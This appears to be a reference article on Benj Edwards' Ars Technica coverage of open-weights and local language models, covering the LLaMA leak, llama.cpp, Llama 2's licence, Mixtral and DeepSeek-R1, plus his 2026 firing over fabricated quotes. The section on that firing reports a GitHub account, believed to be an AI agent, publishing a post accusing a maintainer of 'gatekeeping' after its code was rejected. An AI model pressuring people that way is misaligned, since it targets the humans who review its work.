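# Benj Edwards' reporting on open-weights and locally run language models

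## Who is Benj Edwards, and what record of his reporting is there?

Benj Edwards is an American technology journalist and computing historian who covered artificial intelligence for the news site Ars Technica from August 2022 until early 2026. During those years, hobbyists became able to download capable language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and run them at home. In March 2023 Edwards covered a program that ran Meta's LLaMA model on laptops, ten days after the model leaked. That July he covered its successor, Llama 2. Ars Technica at first called Llama 2 open source but later stopped using that term for it.

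Ars Technica's website blocked the research software that gathered sources for this reference, so this account of Edwards' articles there is second-hand. It draws on quotations and descriptions by other people, on what Edwards has published elsewhere, and on documents about the events he covered. For some articles, little more than a headline and a date is available. Headlines are poor evidence of what a reporter thinks, partly because editors often write them.

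### Career

Edwards wrote about old computers before he covered AI. He grew up in Raleigh, North Carolina, the son of an electronics engineer, and in November 2005 he started Vintage Computing and Gaming, a blog about the history of computers and video games. Its *About the Editor* page lists PC World, Wired, Macworld and 1UP among the publications he later wrote for. He began freelancing in 2007. Harry McCracken, who worked at PC World and became his longtime editor, recalls in *VC&G Interview* (2015) that Edwards sent the magazine an unsolicited article that year on the ten worst PC keyboards of all time. From 2020 to 2022 Edwards wrote computer history for the website How-To Geek.

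Edwards joined Ars Technica in August 2022 as its AI and machine learning reporter, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He also kept writing about technology history. In *Benj Writes Tech History at Ars Technica*, Edwards (2023) counted 23 pieces on technology history or nostalgia from about his first eight months there. In 2024, MIT Press published a book on Nintendo's Virtual Boy console that he wrote with José Zagal.

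Edwards writes on his personal website that he founded the AI beat at Ars Technica. He also claims several firsts, including the first news stories about prompt injection (inserting hostile instructions into the text a model reads) and about private medical photos in AI training data. He says he popularised the word "confabulation" for the false statements that language models produce. These are his own claims, though a long article he published on confabulation in April 2023 is consistent with the last one.

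### Weights, open weights and local models

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. *17 posts tagged “benj-edwards”*, a page of programmer Simon Willison's blog entries on Edwards' work, includes one of Edwards' own explanations. In his example, the OpenAI model GPT-3 usually continues "Mary had a" with "little lamb", because the nursery rhyme probably appears thousands of times in its training text. If "In the hospital" comes first, the likely continuation becomes something like "baby".

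A model stores what it learns in training as numbers, usually billions of them, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model, given suitable software and enough memory. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT on servers it controls, and users send their questions there. An open-weights model is one whose weights people can download, whatever its licence or training data. A local model runs on the user's own machine, by which Willison, in *165 posts tagged “local-llms”*, means consumer hardware such as laptops and phones.

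On 11 March 2023, in the week of Edwards' first known article on the subject, Willison (2023) got the smallest version of LLaMA, with about 7 billion weights, to run on a MacBook Pro. He used llama.cpp, which the developer Georgi Gerganov had released the day before. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 7 billion weights fill roughly 14 gigabytes. Gerganov's script stored each weight in 4 bits instead, which is called quantization and saves memory but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, the weights alone would fill about 3.5 gigabytes. Willison's file was 4 gigabytes because a quantized file also holds scaling factors for turning the 4-bit codes back into approximate weights. Once the file was on the disk, the model needed no internet connection or company's server.

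The LLaMA on Willison's laptop was a local model, but it was not open source, because Meta had offered the weights to approved researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Open-source terms let anyone use, study, modify and share a work for any purpose. Those four freedoms come from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software and was drafting one for AI in 2024. "Source-available" describes material that the publisher puts up for download under a licence that restricts some users or uses.

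Having the weights also lets people fine-tune a model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can add abilities or remove the developer's safeguards, so arguments about open weights are often about misuse.

### The articles on record

Outside sources identify three articles by Edwards that deal directly with open-weights models or what to call them, and one relevant quotation. The last two entries use the date of Willison's post.

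| Date | Article | What others report of it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | *You can now run a GPT-3-level AI model…* (the headline goes on to name laptops, phones and the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer) | Its subject is llama.cpp. Later accounts of the program cite it on performance without specialised hardware. |
| 18 July 2023 | *Meta launches LLaMA-2, a source-available AI model that allows commercial applications* | It covers the release of Llama 2. Ars Technica changed its description of the licence after publication. |
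| 23 July 2024 | Known only from a quotation | Willison copied out a passage that doubts the value of benchmarks. |
| 27 August 2024 | *Debate over “open source AI” term brings new push to formalize definition* | Willison linked to it and discussed the draft definition that it reported. |

The July 2024 quotation is the only entry that gives Edwards' own judgement in his own words. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and developers tend to announce a new model with a table of its scores. Edwards wrote that benchmarks "aren't necessarily scientifically sound" and miss what it is like to use a model. He preferred leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and he called this approach "vibemarking". Willison posted the passage on the day that Meta released Llama 3.1, an open-weights model. Edwards names no particular model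 in it, so the passage is evidence of a general distrust of benchmark scores but little evidence of his opinion of Llama 3.1.

The August 2024 entry is less useful than it looks, because Willison spends nearly all of it on the Open Source Initiative's draft and doesn't mention what Edwards thought of it. The draft required an approved licence for a system's code and weights but did not require the release of its training data. Willison found that disappointing at first, then decided it was pragmatic, since no model trained only on openly licensed data came close to the leading open-weights ones.

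Willison's page is still the fullest outside record of Edwards' AI reporting, with 17 entries from February 2023 to August 2025, but it is far from a neutral sample. Willison had some part in the work covered by more than half of the entries. Edwards often used him as a source, and six entries are about articles that quote him, on subjects from an Iowa school district's use of ChatGPT to pick books for removal to the fashion for "vibe coding". Another is about the April 2023 article on why chatbots make things up, which Willison helped to review. Two more are about a live discussion the two held in November 2024 on the erratic early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat. Most of the other entries are passages by Edwards that Willison thought worth copying out.

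The list also has no entries about the LLaMA leak, llama.cpp, the French company Mistral or the Chinese company DeepSeek among its 17, although Willison has written a great deal about local models. These large gaps don't show that Edwards ignored those subjects, because the list omits his March 2023 article about llama.cpp.

In July 2023 Edwards reported on a study claiming that ChatGPT had got worse. He quoted Willison, who doubted the claim but complained that OpenAI changed its models without explaining the changes, and asked how developers could build dependable software on top of them. Willison was not arguing for local models, but one practical reason people give for wanting them is that weights on a user's own disk stay the same until the user replaces them.

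### The retraction and dismissal of 2026

Edwards lost his job over a story about an AI agent, meaning a language model set up to carry out tasks by itself. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, had rejected a code change from a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun, which he believed was an AI agent. A blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" then appeared under the account's name. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, and on 13 February 2026 Ars Technica ran a story about it by Edwards and Kyle Orland, the site's senior gaming editor.

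Several quotations in the story were invented. In one example given in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, Shambaugh warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Nothing like it appeared in the blog post that the story cited, and Shambaugh said that he had never spoken to Ars Technica. 404 Media could not establish whether MJ Rathbun was an agent acting alone or a person posing as one. It reported that the story disappeared later that same Friday, but according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, the story was replaced with an editor's note two days later.

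Edwards took full responsibility in a statement on Bluesky on 15 February. He wrote that he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool failed because, according to TheWrap, the post's references to harassment triggered a content policy. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and quoted it in the story without checking it against the original. He said that he and Orland had written the text of the article themselves and that Orland had no part in the error. He also acknowledged the irony of a reporter who covers AI making this mistake.

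The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the episode a "serious failure of our standards". Ars Technica forbids AI-generated material unless it is clearly labelled and serves as a demonstration. Fisher wrote that the site had reviewed recent work and found no other problems, and that "at this time, this appears to be an isolated incident". On 27 February the creative director, Aurich Lawson, told readers that the review was complete and that the site did not comment on personnel decisions. By the next day Edwards' biography on the site was in the past tense. Dupré made the dismissal public in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, written for the news site Futurism. Neither Ars Technica nor its owner, Condé Nast, answered Futurism's questions, and Edwards said he could not comment. Roush (2026) covered the story for the trade site Talking Biz News on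 3 March, in *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*.

For Edwards' earlier reporting, the retraction matters most where an article depends on somebody's exact words. The invented quotations were published because he didn't check them against a public blog post, so readers of his other articles have good reason to check quotations against the originals where those still exist. The retraction is a much weaker reason to doubt the date Llama 2 came out or whether its licence contained a given clause, since Meta's own documents establish such facts.

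Fisher's finding is limited evidence, because he issued it two days after the story ran and "recent work" may not include articles from 2023. Claude Code, the tool that set off this chain of events, did not exist until 2025, so it cannot have affected the first LLaMA articles, but ChatGPT was available to Edwards for nearly all of his time at the site. There is a little evidence against the idea that invented quotations were a habit. Willison reposted his own remarks from several of Edwards' 2023 and 2024 articles without complaining that they were wrong, and he published the full text he had sent for the March 2025 article on vibe coding. However, Willison is a friendly witness, and these are only a handful of articles, none of them about open-weights models.

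Edwards has continued to publish about AI, mostly as a hobbyist. In *Apple II Agent*, a post of 9 November on his old blog, Edwards (2026) describes a system that lets someone type a request for a program on an Apple IIe, a 1980s home computer, and have the program appear in the machine's memory. Claude writes the program in BASIC or assembly language, and a Mac tests it in an emulator before sending it to the Apple. Claude runs on a company's servers and the Apple is only a terminal for it, so this is not local AI. But in the same post he mentions a game he made for the 1980s Nintendo console that has a language model built in, which he believes is the first of its kind.

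## What happened when LLaMA leaked and began to run on laptops?

Edwards published his article on 13 March 2023, seventeen days after Meta announced LLaMA. By then, somebody had leaked the weights, and a Bulgarian developer had written a program that could run them on a laptop without a specialised chip. Several of the people involved published notes as they went, so most of the story is also documented outside Edwards' article.

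### The release and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February as a set of four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would decide case by case which researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could have them. It said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse.

Meta had kept the models small on purpose to make them cheaper to run. A developer pays to train a model once, but somebody pays every time it runs. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta made up for the small size with extra training text. Earlier research on how to spend a fixed training budget had recommended about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 10 billion weights. Meta gave its smallest model a trillion tokens and found it was still improving.

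The LLaMA paper's best-known result was that LLaMA 13B, with 13 billion weights, beat OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, on most benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, LLaMA 13B scored 46.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. LLaMA 13B also beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which the paper gives a GPT-3 score. The smallest model, LLaMA 7B, did worse than GPT-3 overall, scoring 35.1% on MMLU and beating it on only two of the seven tests.

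The weights leaked about a week after Meta announced LLaMA. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the leak to a Thursday evening, which would be 2 March, when a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives the date as Friday, 3 March. Torrent users download files from one another's computers, so Meta had no single copy to take down. Someone proposed on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA that the company add the torrent link.

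Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the LLaMA leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that its way of releasing models still balanced "responsibility and openness", and began sending takedown requests for copies of the weights. Warnings of misuse followed within days, and Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that the leak had intensified the debate over open AI research.

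The takedowns had little chance of keeping up. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, explained why in an interview with The Verge on 6 March, which he later published in full. He had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, when he found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker among the pieces he already had. The link still worked, and Presser was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour. He shared the link publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes putting a complete copy on a storage service with free downloads, and he assumed that thousands of people used it. He also guessed that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could trace the person through the link.

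### How llama.cpp worked

Most home computers could not run the leaked files. Willison (2026) points out in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”* that Meta's code required Nvidia graphics hardware and CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on that hardware. A model the size of GPT-3 usually needed several of Nvidia's A100 chips, which cost more than $8,000 each at the time.

On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a rewrite of LLaMA's code that let the model run on ordinary computers without an Nvidia chip. He had already done the same for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. "This was hacked in an evening," he wrote in the program's instructions, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, adding that he had no idea whether it worked correctly.

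Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in plain C and C++, which compile directly into processor instructions. Meta's code depended on PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, but llama.cpp needed no outside libraries to run a model. It ran on the CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer. To produce each token, a language model like LLaMA has to do multiplications with nearly all of its weights. Graphics chips suit this work because they do thousands of multiplications at once. A CPU does far fewer, but Gerganov used special instructions in Apple's processors that handle several numbers together, and that was fast enough for a model as small as LLaMA 7B.

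The other obstacle was memory. At its original 16 bits per weight, even LLaMA 7B left little or no room for anything else on a laptop with 16 gigabytes, so Gerganov's program quantized the weights to four bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program divided the weights into small blocks and gave each block its own scale.

Suppose the weights in one block lie between −0.7 and 0.7. The program can number the steps from −7 to 7 and record, once for the whole block, that each step is worth 0.1. A weight of 0.34 becomes a 3. When the model runs, the program multiplies 3 by 0.1 and gets 0.3, which is slightly wrong, but storing the 3 takes about a quarter of the space of the original weight.

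Users could do all this by typing a few commands, which Willison recorded in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*. One script converted Meta's 13-gigabyte file to llama.cpp's format without changing its size, and a second cut it to 3.9 gigabytes.

To estimate how much memory a model needs, multiply the number of weights by the bits per weight, then divide by eight to get bytes:

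| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA 33B | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |

The model names round the sizes (LLaMA 7B has 6.7 billion weights), and the table leaves out the scales. Including the scales, Gerganov's first file used about 5 bits per weight, and the program needed another 512 megabytes of working memory. At 5 bits per weight, LLaMA 65B would take about 41 gigabytes. Gerganov's first version supported only LLaMA 7B, but he wrote that a MacBook with 64 gigabytes should "in theory" be able to run the largest model, and the 41-gigabyte estimate supports this.

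He did not yet know how much the rounding harmed the models' text. llama.cpp's slightly later instructions, *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, added Linux and Windows to the supported systems and asked readers not to judge the models by his program's results.

### The first runs

Other people had the program running on much weaker machines within three days. Willison collected their reports in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). The last column of this table assumes that 100 words take about 130 tokens.

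| Machine | Who ran it | Date | Time per token | Time for 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac with an Apple processor | Georgi Gerganov | 10 March | 0.06 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 GB of memory | Artem Andreenko | 12 March | about 10 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Google Pixel 6 phone | Anish Thite | 13 March | 26 seconds | 56 minutes |

The Mac generated text faster than most people read. The other two were demonstrations, impractical for real work. The quantized file was about as large as the Raspberry Pi's memory, so the Pi was probably reading part of the model from its much slower storage card for every token.

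Gerganov and Andreenko both used LLaMA 7B, and Thite almost certainly did too, given how little memory phones have. Support for LLaMA 13B arrived almost immediately, and Willison was running it on his MacBook Pro on 11 March.

### What "GPT-3-class" meant

Willison described LLaMA as a "GPT-3 class" model, and two days later Edwards' article used "GPT-3-level" in its headline for a model running on a laptop, phone and Raspberry Pi. Both phrases were based on Meta's benchmark scores. They were reasonable for LLaMA 13B but generous for LLaMA 7B, which was clearly weaker than GPT-3 by Meta's figures. Even the 13B scores came from tests Meta ran before anyone rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. The headline therefore suits the laptop much better than the phone or the Pi.

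The GPT-3 in Meta's comparison was also the original 2020 model, and OpenAI had since built much better ones. Touvron and colleagues cite an MMLU score of 77.4% for a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, well above the score of even LLaMA 65B.

The larger difference for someone used to ChatGPT was that LLaMA did not hold a conversation. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions, but LLaMA had only learned to continue text. Presser called it a "completion engine" and compared it to autocomplete. Instead of asking what the theory of relativity is, he advised typing "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and letting the model finish the sentence.

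Willison's notes show that LLaMA 7B correctly continued "The first man on the moon was" with Neil Armstrong, his age and the date of the landing. It also completed a short Python function that worked. When Willison typed "Step by step guide to raise the dead", a request that ChatGPT refuses, the model produced what looks like a catalogue entry for a book about witchcraft instead of instructions. He could not find a prompt that made it summarise a text.

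Willison asked for pun names for a coffee shop run by otters and got "The Owl and the Pussycat Café" and a dozen others that didn't mention otters. LLaMA 13B did a little better with beavers until it got stuck and wrote "Beaver Beaver Beaver Beaver". Willison concluded from the otter names that good puns need a much larger model, but the repeated beavers may have had a different cause. Presser had found that Meta's code made LLaMA look worse than it was, partly because it lacked a repetition penalty, a setting that makes the model less likely to choose words it has just used. Neither Gerganov's first instructions nor the list of options in Willison's notes mentions such a setting. Presser thought LLaMA felt very close to GPT-3 with better settings, though this was one enthusiast's impression after a few hours of asking it about Star Trek.

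On 6 March Presser predicted that somebody would turn LLaMA into a personal ChatGPT within two years at most. A week later, a Stanford laboratory partly fulfilled that prediction by releasing Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca was trained without the human feedback that Presser had in mind, but people could now give a small local model an instruction and expect it to attempt the task.

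### The comparison with Stable Diffusion

In August 2022, Stable Diffusion's developers released the image generator for anyone to download. People could run it on their own computers, and programmers could change how it worked. Willison credited that release with starting the wave of interest in generative AI that ChatGPT later accelerated. He cited ControlNet, an extension built by outsiders, which he thought had put Stable Diffusion ahead of its closed competitors, Midjourney and DALL-E.

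In March 2023 he argued that the same thing was happening to language models. Dozens of downloadable models already existed, but he had found none that was easy to run at home, good enough to be useful and open enough to tinker with. Meta's figures support his point about quality. GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model with 20 billion weights, scored 33.6% on MMLU, slightly below LLaMA 7B, which has about a third as many weights.

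The comparison is weaker on licensing. Stable Diffusion's developers intended it for the public, whereas building a product on LLaMA would have broken Meta's terms. Willison predicted at the time that, unless Meta relaxed the licence, LLaMA would serve mainly as proof that local language models were feasible, and people would build on something else. Meta relaxed its terms with Llama 2 that July, so his prediction was never tested.

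He was right that outsiders would build quickly. By 27 March Gerganov had combined LLaMA with Whisper and the Mac's built-in speech synthesiser to make an assistant he could talk to offline. Four days later he had adapted his software to run Cerebras-GPT, a model with an open-source licence, so his tools no longer depended on leaked weights.

### Local models in 2026

Much of the software for running models at home now relies on llama.cpp. On 20 February 2026, Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which hosts open-weights models for download. gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026) reports that the same team will keep maintaining llama.cpp as a community-run, open-source project, with long-term resources from Hugging Face. The team also plans to make llama.cpp easier for casual users and to support new models with almost a single click.

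The models have improved far more in ability than in speed. In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running it from a 17-gigabyte file, about the size of LLaMA 33B at 4 bits. On his laptop, it located the pelicans in a photograph and then wrote a working web page for drawing boxes around them. On a small Nvidia desktop computer, it searched a codebase and explained how part of the code worked. He thought it would have competed with the best proprietary models of a year earlier.

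It produced between 15 and 30 tokens a second, compared with about 16 in Gerganov's first run in 2023. The processor has to read nearly the whole file from memory for each token, so producing 20 tokens a second requires reading about 340 gigabytes a second. Two of OpenAI's hosted models were faster, at 74 and 184 tokens a second.

Slow output is a bigger nuisance than it used to be, because recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At its default setting, Qwen took 21 minutes to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With reasoning off, it needed just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. Reasoning also improved accuracy in a test that Willison (2026) describes in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, where the same model added pairs of numbers and gave the answers in words. It got 24% right without reasoning and 167 out of 169 with it.

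Many open-weights models are still too big for a laptop. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen3.6-27B* that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B takes up 807 gigabytes on Hugging Face. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would need about 200 gigabytes. Google's smallest Gemma 4 model, by contrast, is a 2.54-gigabyte download that Willison found fast and useful on an iPhone. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that runs on Willison's laptop, under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence and without the vetting it had required for LLaMA.

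Setting up a local model can still go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Gerganov warned in March 2026 that people were chaining together fragile components from different developers, and that whatever they saw was probably "still broken in some subtle way". But by June he was using Qwen3.6-27B almost every day for small jobs on his own projects.

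## What did Llama 2, Mistral and DeepSeek release, and was it open source?

Meta, Mistral AI and DeepSeek released models whose weights people could download and use commercially. Mistral and DeepSeek used standard open-source licences. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2, with restrictions that open-source licences may not contain. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a stricter definition for AI. None of the three models meets it, because their developers disclosed too little about the training data.

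### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each came in a base version and a version fine-tuned for chat. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also describes a model with 34 billion weights, which Meta held back because it had not had time to red-team the model (attack it on purpose to find unsafe behaviour).

Meta trained the new models on 2 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for the two smallest LLaMA models. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, close to the 70.0% of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but far below GPT-4's 86.4%. It was weaker at programming, solving 29.9% of the short coding problems in HumanEval, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4.

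Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) let people use, change and redistribute the models for free, including in commercial products. Two of its terms became contentious.

Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission to use Llama 2, and Meta could refuse it. Meta counted users in the month before Llama 2's release, so companies that passed 700 million later were unaffected. In practice, the term restricted only a few companies that were already very large, most of them Meta's competitors.

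Meta also banned all users, however small, from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A student, for example, could fine-tune Llama 2 but could not train another company's model on practice questions that Llama 2 had written. Willison (2024) wrote that researchers had mostly ignored the ban. Meta dropped the ban a year later, with Llama 3.1.

### The argument over the name

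In its announcement, Meta (2023) called Llama 2 "open source". It argued that releasing models openly would give businesses and researchers tools they could not afford to build, and would make the models safer because many outsiders could look for faults and help fix them. Meta added that researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. These are reasons to publish weights, whatever the release is called, and Meta did not explain why a licence with a user limit counted as open source.

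The Open Source Initiative asked Meta to stop calling Llama 2 open source. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* lists two of the ten points in the Initiative's definition of open-source software that Llama 2 fails. The 700-million-user limit breaks point 5, which rules out discrimination against persons or groups. Meta's acceptable use policy breaks point 6, which rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour. The policy prohibits whole areas of work, including critical infrastructure and controlled substances, where the Initiative thought the models might do a lot of good. It argued that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be useful for. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence let users decide what to use it for.

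Ars Technica changed its headline during this dispute. The Open Source Initiative's (2023) list of press coverage, dated 20 July, includes the headline "Meta launches Llama 2, a source-available AI model that allows commercial applications [Updated]". The list doesn't include outlet names, but the wording matches the headline of Edwards' article from two days earlier. Llama 2 is still described as "open-source" in another headline on the list. "Source-available" was the accurate term, given the licence's restrictions. It is unclear from the list whether Edwards or an editor made the change, or whether the Initiative had requested it.

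### A definition for AI

For ordinary software, "open source" means that people get the source code, the form in which a programmer would choose to change the program. A language model has no exact equivalent, because nobody writes its weights by hand or can read them. They come from running training code on a huge collection of text. The Open Source Initiative therefore had to decide which of the weights, training code and text a developer must share.

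The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024, after Edwards had reported on a draft in August. The definition requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The draft that Willison quoted in his post on Edwards' article required little more than that. The final version also requires a list of all the publicly available data and where to get it, and another of data that third parties provide or sell.

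Some critics wanted developers to release all the training data, because outsiders can't fully check or reproduce a model without it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. For example, a hospital can't legally publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar dataset.

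Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Five passed, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama 2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative described these results as part of drafting the definition, not as certifications.

Meta rejected the definition. According to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), a spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions did not cover the complexities of current models. This is a fair point about training data, which the Initiative took about a year of drafting to settle. Llama 2 would still not qualify, because its license limits who may use it, and such a limit disqualifies any program, however simple.

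The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* made much the same argument about the next generation of models. It complained that Meta had added new restrictions, including one that excluded people in the European Union, and had kept all the old ones. The second complaint was not quite right, since Meta had by then lifted the ban on improving other models.

### Mixtral 8x7B

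Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B on 11 December 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use the model for any purpose. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) describes it as a "sparse mixture-of-experts network", a design that lets a large model run as fast as a much smaller one.

Mixtral passes each token through a stack of 32 layers. A layer in a language model normally contains one feedforward block, a large group of weights that processes each token separately. Each of Mixtral's layers has eight such blocks, called experts. A small set of weights called the router scores each expert for the current token, and only the two highest-scoring experts process it.

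The router then uses softmax, the standard formula, to convert the two scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the layer combines the experts' outputs in those proportions. If the top two scores are 2 and 1, the first expert's proportion is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the second's is 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion weights in total but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. The name suggests 8 × 7 = 56 billion, but the total is smaller because the experts share some of the weights. The total and per-token figures imply that each expert has about 5.6 billion weights of its own across all the layers and that the shared part has about 1.6 billion.

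Mixtral's design reduces computation but not memory use. The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, so the computer has to keep all eight in memory. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Mixtral of Experts* that memory use is proportional to the total of 47 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, Mixtral needs about 23 gigabytes, while an ordinary model with 13 billion weights needs 6.5.

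Someone who only wants help with biology also can't delete the experts on other subjects, because the experts aren't divided by subject. Jiang and colleagues found that the router used nearly the same mix of experts for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers in LaTeX. The routing seemed to depend more on syntax. In program code, for instance, the spaces that indent a line always went to the same experts.

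Mixtral still suited home computers with plenty of memory. At 4 bits per weight, a laptop reads about 6.5 gigabytes of weights per token with Mixtral and about 35 gigabytes with Llama 2 70B. In Mistral's own tests, Mixtral also scored higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU (70.6% to 69.9%) and HumanEval (40.2% to 29.3%).

Mixtral failed the Open Source Initiative's test even though its licence was open source. Mistral said in its announcement only that the training data came from "the open Web", which is too vague for anyone to build an equivalent model. Mistral also described Mixtral in the announcement both as having "open weights" and as the "best open-source model".

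### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. OpenAI already sold access to one called o1, but anyone could download R1, which DeepSeek described as equal to o1.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company trained it. DeepSeek began with V3, its existing language model, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. A mathematics answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of tests. For each problem the model generated 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for keeping its working inside the required markers, and the training program compared it with the rest of the group:

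advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too much in one step.

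The model received no examples of good reasoning at this stage, but its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other methods. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for staying in one language, and more training on writing and general questions. The language reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the output.

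R1 is far too large for a laptop. It has 671 billion weights but, like Mixtral, uses only some of them for each token (37 billion, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek R1*, 2025). In *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, Willison (2025) gave its size as over 650 gigabytes. His MacBook, with 64 gigabytes of memory, could run models of up to about 50 gigabytes.

DeepSeek therefore also released six distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. It made them from existing open-weights models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. This table compares the memory that the models need:

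| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 35 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 23 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 336 GB |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 GB |

Willison ran the last of these from an 8.5-gigabyte file, at about 8 bits per weight. When he asked it for a joke about a pelican and a walrus who run a tea room, it wrote 20 paragraphs of deliberation and then a joke he called awful, though he found the deliberation fascinating. The next day he ran a distilled model with 70 billion weights from a 34-gigabyte file.

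The names of the distilled models caused some confusion because Ollama, a popular program for running local models, offered them as different sizes of "deepseek-r1". Many people who believed they had R1 on their laptops must have had a Qwen or Llama model with extra training.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's output, which Meta had forbidden with Llama 2. It put the MIT licence on all six distilled models too, but Willison doubted that it could do so for the two based on Llama. The software company Modular lists the distilled models under the licences of the models they came from.

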